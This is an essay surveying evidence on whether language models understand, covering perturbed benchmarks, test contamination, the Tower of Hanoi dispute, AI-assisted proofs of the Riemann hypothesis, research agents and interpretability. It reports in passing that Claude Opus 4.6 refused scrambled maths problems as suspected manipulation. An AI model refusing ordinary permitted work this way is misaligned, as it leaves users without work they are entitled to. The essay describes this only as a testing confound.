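The gap between familiar and altered questions has closed for some changes and some models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, mixed in a second problem letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. Where necessary, they told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while the small open model Nemotron-7B lost 53%. All the models did fairly well when the prompt redefined ordinary words, such as making "most" mean "least".

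Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. Counting refusals as mistakes would have made this look like a failure of mathematics. Gemini's remaining losses also seem to come from difficulty reading the text. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran back and forth along the columns, although the mathematics was the same.

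Other changes to the questions still cause large drops in accuracy. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on the published inputs, but only 79.6% of the time on altered inputs. Familiarity probably accounted for part of the first score, unless the altered inputs were much harder. Even so, GPT-5.2 evidently worked out most of the altered cases, and its score on them was higher than the best open model's score on the published inputs (67.3%).

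Spelling errors can also lower a model's score. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 97% on school mathematics problems in clean text and 82% when the text contained swapped letters. Errors of the kind people make by hitting the wrong key lowered its score by an average of 14.7 points in reasoning mode and about 9 in standard mode. Each test had only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but 15 points is harder to explain that way. A typing error can also remove information needed for the answer, and then even a model capable of understanding the original problem could get it wrong.

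### Unknown training data and the ageing of tests

Nobody outside the laboratories can say how unfamiliar a question is to a model. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two public tests were in GPT-4's training data, but developers do not disclose most of what their models learn from. As Arakelyan told Ananya, only a company that released its data could settle whether a model had seen a test. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty, because some of their altered rules probably appear online. This uncertainty weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure, since having seen a question before does not make the test unfair to a model that gets it wrong.

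Publishing a test makes the problem worse, because later models can train on it. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, so good results on the same 100 problems in 2026 could come from better reasoning or from training on the problems. The disguised competition problems kept their original answers, so a model that decoded enough of the text to recognise a published problem could have recalled its answer. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how new tests for language models are created and solved "with clockwork regularity".

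One remedy is to keep the questions private. *PotARCin* includes 50 handmade puzzles from outside the public ARC set for this purpose. But testing a company's model usually requires sending the questions to the company's servers, so they stay secret only as long as nobody there uses them. The public also has to trust a private set without inspecting it, so an ambiguous question may remain in it for years.

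Another remedy is to generate new questions automatically. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that produces puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight open models averaged 54% on the original puzzles, which had been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. Leaked answers may explain some of that gap, but some of it probably arises because the new puzzles are harder. The new counting puzzles, for example, show their totals in a more complicated way. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, which would be surprising if leaks were the main reason for the higher scores on the original puzzles.

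Generating test questions also lets researchers test the same rule many times. Mondorf and colleagues used ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of all grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of puzzles and all ten on 23%. If its chance of solving each grid had been 63% on every puzzle, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of puzzles. It must therefore have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for others, which a test with one grid per puzzle could not have shown.

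A generator is no longer a reliable test once it is public, however, because developers can train models on its puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on 24 examples of each puzzle instead of the usual three. It then got all ten grids right on 58% of puzzles, well ahead of every large model. Training a model on the generator's output could presumably bring a similar improvement without making the model any better at unfamiliar puzzles.

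Questions that nobody has answered yet avoid the problem of leaked answers. The recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics that Mitchell discusses are strong evidence in this respect, because there was no published solution to memorise. Unanswered questions are less useful for routine testing, because most subjects have few of them and experts can take a long time to check the answers.

The third remedy is to control difficulty. Testers can use numbers of the same length, check separately that the model has understood any new instructions, and give people both versions of the test. The cleanest control is a pair of questions that are almost identical but have different answers, as in the Winograd Schema Challenge.

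### A probe for one suspected shortcut

Suppose a tester suspects that a model turns every number in a word problem into a step of the calculation. The tester writes 60 private templates that each produce two versions of a problem. For example, in one version, five of the kiwis Oliver picks on Sunday are smaller than average, and the answer is 190. In the other, he throws five of them away because they are rotten, and the answer is 185. The numbers and length are nearly the same in both versions, but the remark about the five kiwis changes the answer only in the second.

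Before running the test, the tester writes down what each process would do:

| Process | Five are smaller | Five are thrown away | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts the five | Wrong | Right | 0% |
| Always ignores the remark | Right | Wrong | 0% |
| Subtracts at random half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time | 25% |
| Works out what the remark changes | Right | Right | Nearly 100% |

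A model that has learned to ignore odd remarks could pass a test in which every such remark is irrelevant, but it can't do well when pairs are scored. The second version of each question needs an extra step, so if a model gets it right and the first version wrong, the likely reason is the suspected shortcut rather than difficulty.

A group of adults should answer all the problems first, and the tester should drop any template on which they disagree. The model then answers each version in a separate conversation, in random order, with several sets of numbers and several wordings. Since the model tends to get problems from the same template all right or all wrong, the tester should treat the result as 60 observations, however many problems the templates produce.

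The tester should use only half of the templates at first and publish those with the results. When the next model appears, the tester should give it both halves. If it scores clearly higher on the published half, and earlier models scored equally well on both, the published templates have probably leaked into its training data, and only its score on the unpublished half should count.

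## When a failure does not show a lack of understanding

If a model gets most of the kiwi pairs wrong, the tester knows that it fails on those questions under those conditions, but has to rule out other causes before concluding that the model doesn't understand them. Similarly, a teacher can't tell from an unfinished exam alone whether the pupil didn't know the subject or ran out of paper.

### Other causes, and how to test for them

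Each test in the table removes one possible cause of failure and leaves the rest of the question as it was.

| Possible cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | The question has two reasonable readings | See whether people disagree about it, then reword it to leave one reading |
| Output limit | The full answer is longer than the model can write | Ask for it in instalments, or in a compact form such as a formula |
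| Splitting into tokens | The model receives a long number in awkward pieces | Write the number with commas, or a word with spaces between its letters |
| Missing tools | The task involves multiplying large numbers | Provide a calculator that does only the operations the model requests |
| Low effort setting | The tester has switched extended reasoning off | Repeat the questions at each setting |
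| Poor prompt | The model can't tell what kind of answer the tester wants | Add solved examples from another subject that show the format |

Raju and Netrapalli mention token splitting, which has no close counterpart in people, as one explanation of arithmetic errors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received long numbers in groups of three digits, counted from the left. The number 1234567 became 123, 456 and 7, so its groups might not line up with those of a shorter number. Singh and Strouse (2024) found that these models added more accurately when commas forced the groups to start from the right, as in 1,234,567. The commas don't change the sum, so the improvement can't come from an easier problem.

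Some changes give away part of the answer. A calculator that solved whole word problems would do the work being tested, and solved examples from the same subject might teach the method. A failure can also have two causes acting together. A model that needs both more room to write and a higher effort setting may gain nothing from either alone, so the tester should also try the changes together.

### Fair comparisons with people

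In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to image recognition the distinction between an underlying ability and what a system does on one occasion. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. These errors don't prove that the networks see nothing as people do, because a network has to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call such a pattern "yellow and black stripes". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the network's labels, the people often picked the same one as the network.

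Firestone recommends giving people the machine's limits, as in that experiment, or giving the machine human limits, such as blurred vision away from the centre of the picture. Where neither is possible, he suggests adapting the task to people and to the machine separately, as psychologists do when they compare species.

In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models. They think people often overlook side conditions that hide a model's ability. Andrew Lampinen's work on deeply nested sentences is an example. Earlier research had found that models handled the grammar of such sentences worse than people did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people.

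Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method because it is unlike the human one. Claude's two-path method for adding 36 and 59, for example, is not what schools teach. On their view, such a method is real competence if it works across the range of cases the ability is supposed to cover.

A critic can reply that an ability which appears only after the right prompt is too fragile to count as understanding. The person who wrote the prompt may have supplied some of the structure, and most users won't know which prompt to write. A defender can also keep excusing failures by naming a new masking condition each time, just as a doubter can explain away every success.

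Some failures are caused by the conditions of a test. A model that can't fit its answer into the space allowed will fail however well it understands the subject. But if a model's answer changes when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning, the failure is itself a sign of weak understanding, because someone who understands a subject can handle altered questions. Anyone who defends a model by blaming the test conditions should say beforehand which condition caused the failure and how removing it would change the result.

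### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

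On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) and fell almost to zero beyond that. Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. In a puzzle about pairs of people crossing a river, Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity.

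*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat that holds three people, yet the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles. The solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles were also too long to write out. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit fits the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191).

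In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance, and the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long, but a decision to stop doesn't explain a wrong move at step 40.

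Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. This is good evidence that a length limit can hide something a model can produce, but weaker evidence of understanding, because such programs are common in textbooks and online, and a model could have memorised one. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools for a similar reason. They compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software could do it, although the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

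Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. To avoid requiring a long answer, they asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time and continued from the resulting position. The model still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

In the river puzzle, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, repeating the same two trips until everyone has crossed. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work and the solver has to plan carefully.

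#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues had also put the solution method into the prompt, and the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same point. The team regards this as a further limitation, since following a method should be easier than finding one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude instead that if the method doesn't help, the models probably had it already and were failing to carry it out.

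To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without extended reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors after 15 steps. Models also made more mistakes when the conversation already contained mistakes they had made. Reasoning removed that effect and let models complete far longer runs. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

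Small errors can add up to what looks like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of solving an *n*-disk Tower of Hanoi perfectly is *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The table shows the result when *p* is 99.7%.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 91% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% |
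| 10 | 1,023 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Less than 0.001% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat a gradual decline in accuracy as evidence of real reasoning and an abrupt collapse as evidence of pattern matching, although they use the same formula to explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls so sharply. They tested six models on nine puzzles and found that newer ones such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro often lasted longer before collapsing. They did not raise the token budget for harder levels, and they counted any formatting error as a failure, so their results still depend on two of the side conditions.

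A constant error rate doesn't fit the original figures either. If the first wrong move comes at around the 40th, the error rate is about 2.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude almost always solved it. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve, so the number of moves already made can't be the whole explanation. Something about the larger puzzles made even the early moves less reliable, and neither side has established what.

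Dividing the work helps a great deal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that assigns each move to a separate agent and takes a vote among several answers. It completed a Hanoi task of over a million moves, about the number needed for 20 disks, without a mistake. Models can evidently choose the next move from a given position very reliably, but the system's designers, not the models, broke the task into steps.

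The original finding still shows a real limit on how long the models of 2025 could follow an exact procedure without tools, but it is weak evidence that they failed to understand the puzzle. Nobody in the dispute tested people under the same conditions, and someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi might also slip while reciting 255 moves with no disks to look at. By Firestone's standard, a fair test would either have people work without disks or give the models a simulated board that shows the position and rejects illegal moves. If people solved the eight-disk puzzle with such a board and a model still couldn't, losing track of the disks would no longer explain the model's failure.

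### Mistakes that people make too

People often make errors that look like a lack of logic. In the Wason selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule. Only about one in ten gives the right answer, A and 7. Many more succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same.

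*Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models also did better on this task when the rule was realistic. Both models and people tended to accept a syllogism when its conclusion was believable. For instance, "All flowers need water; all roses need water; so all roses are flowers" is invalid, but easy to accept because roses are flowers.

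Most people fail the card task even though they understand the word "if", so a model's failure on the same task doesn't show that it lacks an understanding that people have. It does show that the model, like most people, doesn't apply the logical rule consistently across subjects. Models may have picked up the bias from text that people wrote, so the shared errors don't establish a shared cause.

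Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, questioned models and people about everyday situations. The models sometimes gave a correct answer for the wrong reason. They also made mistakes that seemed catastrophic but came from applying the wrong picture of the situation, often much as people do. In a well-known human example, many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer two. They understand the story and know that the ark was Noah's, but they miss the wrong name in the question.

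Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that researchers may need to re-examine some earlier tests of human understanding. If a model can pass a test by associating words, people may have passed it that way too.

### Old models and conclusions about AI

A failure is also weak evidence about AI in general if the tester used an old model or a weak configuration. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often this happens in academic research. They identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

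In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. But its estimated size depends heavily on when the tests were run, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and among the 746 papers that gave a usable date it was 3.52.

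The audit's findings about reporting don't depend on it. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of about the models tested. Among papers with available full text that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from a low effort setting.

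Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that negative verdicts on AI come mainly from tests of outdated models. If anything, papers with negative conclusions tested models slightly closer to the frontier, by 0.29 points, though the difference could easily be chance. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the failures would disappear. A paper that reports that GPT-4o mini is bad at diagnosis may well be right about that model, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI can't diagnose.

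### When repeated failure becomes strong evidence

The writer Gwern Branwen, discussing GPT-3 in 2020, claimed that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Critics had asked GPT-3 how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it had given a number. Another user then wrote a prompt in which the reply to nonsense questions was "yo be real". With that prompt, GPT-3 rejected nonsense questions and still answered sensible ones. It had been able to tell them apart, but the original prompt hadn't indicated that it could reject a question.

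A correct answer proves that a model knows something only if the model couldn't easily have guessed or memorised it. If a tester tries 20 prompts on a question with four options, a model that guesses each time has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once. A prompt that helps a model answer some questions correctly should therefore also work on new ones before anyone treats it as having revealed an ability.

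Failures can make it very likely that a model lacks an ability if the conditions vary enough, though they can't prove it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a given question format completely masks an ability, and that a model with the ability fails 2% of the time when the format doesn't mask it. A model without the ability always fails. One failure is then 3.2 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. Nineteen more failures in the same format raise this ratio only to 3.3, because the format may have masked the ability every time. But one failure in each of four formats gives a ratio of about 100, as long as the formats don't share a cause of failure.

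Pushkin and Abbé (2026) give a real case in *LEAD* in which repetition misleads. In a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of *n* counters, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked OpenAI's o4-mini for one move at a time. The model was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more counters a side it was wrong more than half the time at a few particular positions. Asking repeatedly and taking a vote didn't help, because the wrong move got the most votes at those positions.

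When o4-mini had to predict the next eight moves instead of one, it did better at exactly the positions where it had had trouble, perhaps because a wrong move soon led to a contradiction. A method that combined these eight-move predictions solved puzzles with up to 13 counters a side, compared with 11 for single-move predictions. Other models had trouble at largely different positions, so the difficulty came more from how each model handled the positions than from the puzzle itself.

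Repeated failure is strong evidence that a model lacks understanding when the failure persists through changes of wording, format and effort, when people succeed with the same information, and when the model does well on similar questions that make the same demands on reading and writing. The evidence is stronger still if a suspected wrong rule predicts the model's wrong answers. Barman and colleagues could not stop their addition models' accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers, and this failure meets several of these conditions.

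## What can be learned when tests find no more errors

Barman and colleagues learned about their addition models from the way the models kept failing. A stronger model may pass every test researchers can think of, and published tests become less informative as later models train on them. Researchers can then try problems that nobody has solved, whose answers the model cannot have memorized, or study the computations inside the model.

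### Proofs that no model could have memorised

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model reported solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 are roughly 9% of the total. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

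On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this check is far stricter than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

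A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a fault in one checker could not have let a mistake through.

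These results rule out the simplest kind of mimicry, because a table of stored answers cannot contain a proof that nobody has written. The models may still have recalled the pieces. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But mathematicians also recall known results, and nobody had found the ones that fit together before.

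A developer who tries 4,000 problems may end up with the few hundred that happen to suit its model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis was not selected this way. For three decades, people had named it in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Anyone who thought that language models could only rearrange familiar arguments should have predicted failure, so the problem was a severe test of that view.

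The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says a late part of the argument depended on a suggestion from Claude. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together. Any estimate of how much of the understanding was Claude's relies on Alpöge's account alone, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

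### Search without understanding

A simple program could, in principle, prove any theorem that has a proof. It would write out every possible piece of Lean code, shortest first, and have Lean check each one. The program would understand mathematics no better than Block's machine understands conversation, but it would be just as impractical, because the number of possible proofs, like the number of possible conversations, grows exponentially with length.

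Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimates each of its results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the problems the model failed on took as long, the total comes to about 32 hours per success. That is far too little for blind search, so the model must have proposed steps far better than random ones. To do that, it must have learned a good deal about which steps help in which situations.

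Search can still make up for a lot of unreliability. Suppose a model has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. In 3,000 independent attempts, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a checker discards a model's failed attempts, readers see only one perfect proof. A mathematician who understood the problem well might need only two attempts to produce a proof that looks equally perfect. The discarded attempts contain the evidence that distinguishes the model from the mathematician.

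Mathematicians also discard many attempts, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be impressive on a problem no one else had solved. The kind of failure matters more than the number. If most of the failed attempts are sensible plans with one gap, the model probably grasped the problem and made a mistake. If they follow no plan, the success depended heavily on the checker picking out a lucky attempt. Testers could do error analysis again if a company published its failed attempts along with its proofs.

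### Errors that readers never see

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, or 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model is wrong. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and readers had had less than a day to look for others. OpenAI warned that results not yet translated into a formal language might contain errors. The figure also leaves out the roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI posted nothing, so it depends on which results were posted as well as on how often the model is wrong.

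Alpöge released the Riemann proof after it passed a check in Lean, which rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the released proof was bound to have no errors. The check is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but almost no evidence of whether the process that produced the proof was insightful or wasteful.

Another attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, became public on the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, which Masullo himself said was far from ready. Yet a number theorist can read it, see what he was trying to do and judge whether a mistake is a slip or a misconception. The proof without mistakes came with no readable paper. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the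 AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

Alpöge expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary. He said he had let it grow long on purpose, because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so its length is only weak evidence that Claude kept whatever worked without seeing which parts mattered.

Asking the model about the proof would reveal more. For example, the Davenport–Heilbronn function closely resembles the one Riemann studied and has a similar symmetry, but some of its zeros lie where the hypothesis would forbid them. A valid proof must use some property that this function lacks, so someone who understands the proof should be able to say which step would fail for it. A model that could do this, or cut the proof to a tenth of its length and explain the main idea, would provide evidence of understanding that the 17 million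 lines do not.

### Work that a program cannot check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which came out ten days before the Riemann proof, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The proof doesn't contradict this, because proving a theorem is about as verifiable as a task can be. Their evidence about open-ended tasks comes from an experiment in AI research.

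In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. It could not look up the findings because they were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

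The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers fell short of their own standard. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

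Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In a counterexample from the same project, reported in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, because it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The task was long and messy, but it had a clear end, unlike a research question, where nobody can say exactly when the answer is good enough.

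Part of the gap may come from which attempts people see. In mathematics, a checker removes bad attempts before anyone reads them, but in open-ended research they reach the reader. A model with the same mixture of good and bad ideas in both fields would look brilliant in one and careless in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents made poor use of this rough check, mostly adding caveats to what they already had.

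The new proofs refute the idea that language models only string together phrases from their training text, at least as a general account of what models do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked that idea in the title of his post about the Riemann proof, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The proofs don't show that the same understanding extends to choosing a research question or noticing that an approach has failed. Even Yudkowsky, who draws alarming conclusions from the Riemann proof, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test".

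The failures in AI research are equally limited as evidence of how well a model understands mathematics. A person can understand number theory deeply and still judge machine-learning experiments poorly, so each result is mainly evidence about understanding of its own subject.

### A network that adds by turning a circle

Looking inside a model can distinguish between processes that always give the same answers. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network that had learned addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are only 12,769 such sums, so a tester could try them all, but a table of the answers would pass that test too.

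Beckmann and Queloz explain the network's method in detail. It treats each number as a position on a circle. If the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle *k* times, the number *a* lies at the angle 2π*ka*/113. The network represents the cosine and sine of the angles for both numbers, then combines them with the formula that pupils learn in trigonometry,

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

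and the matching formula for the sine. This amounts to turning the circle by the first angle and then by the second. A total above 112 goes past the starting point and lands in the right place, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113. It then scores every possible answer *c*:

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The score is highest for the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113 and the cosine is 1. But with only one value of *k*, the network would be vulnerable to small errors, as the scores for 55 + 71 show. The values 1 and 20 are only for illustration.

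| Possible answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With *k* = 1, the neighbouring answer 14 scores almost as well as 13. With *k* = 20, 14 scores much lower than 13, but 30 scores very close to it. 13 has a clearly higher total than either, although the total for 19 is still fairly close. The network used five values of *k*, which left only the right answer with a high score on every circle.

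To find out when this method replaced memorised answers, Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different points in training. They removed the trigonometric parts to test how well it could answer from memory, and kept only those parts to test how well it could calculate. They found that the network first memorised its examples, then built the method while it still had the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply only in the last phase. Just before that, a tester who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that the network had merely memorised its examples, although it had already learned how to calculate.

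The method appeared only when training also penalised large weights, which worked against storing thousands of separate answers. The modulus 113 is also built into the method, so the network can't switch to another, just as the carrying machine can't carry at eight. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, which training fixes in place, and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem.

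### Partial rules in language models

Language models do ordinary arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced the parts of several open models that matter for arithmetic. They found that individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers or the answer falling within a certain range, and that each neuron made the answers that fitted its pattern more likely. Together, these partial rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers found neither a general procedure nor a store of memorised sums.

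A few such rules can together determine an answer that no single rule specifies. If one favours answers in the nineties, another favours odd numbers and a third favours multiples of five, only 95 satisfies all three. Claude adds 36 and 59 in a similar way, using parallel paths that Anthropic described in 2025. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one mechanism put the total near 92, another indicated that it ended in 95 and a third indicated that its last digit was 5.

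Whether this counts as understanding addition depends on how well the rules cover it. The rules are about real properties of numbers, and combining them gives right answers to sums the model has never seen. But the collection may have gaps wherever training gave too little practice, whereas a carrying procedure works in every column for the same reason. A tester who knew the rules could predict errors by looking for sums that few of them cover.

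Claude's claim that it had carried the one would not have helped such a tester. An examiner would have given a pupil full marks for that explanation, but in Claude's case would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the sum was done. Asking a model how it reached an answer produces another answer, which can also sound right because it resembles what people write.

### Two networks with the same picture

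In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared small networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained a second network of the same structure to reproduce the skull, using the standard method of gradually reducing errors.

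The two skulls look the same, so the output does not show how the networks differ. Kumar and colleagues examined what each neuron contributed and found that the networks were organised completely differently. The Picbreeder network built the skull from meaningful parts and used its symmetry. The trained network scattered the parts of the image over many neurons and mixed them together.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time to see how each change would affect the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had nothing to do with mouths or eyes.

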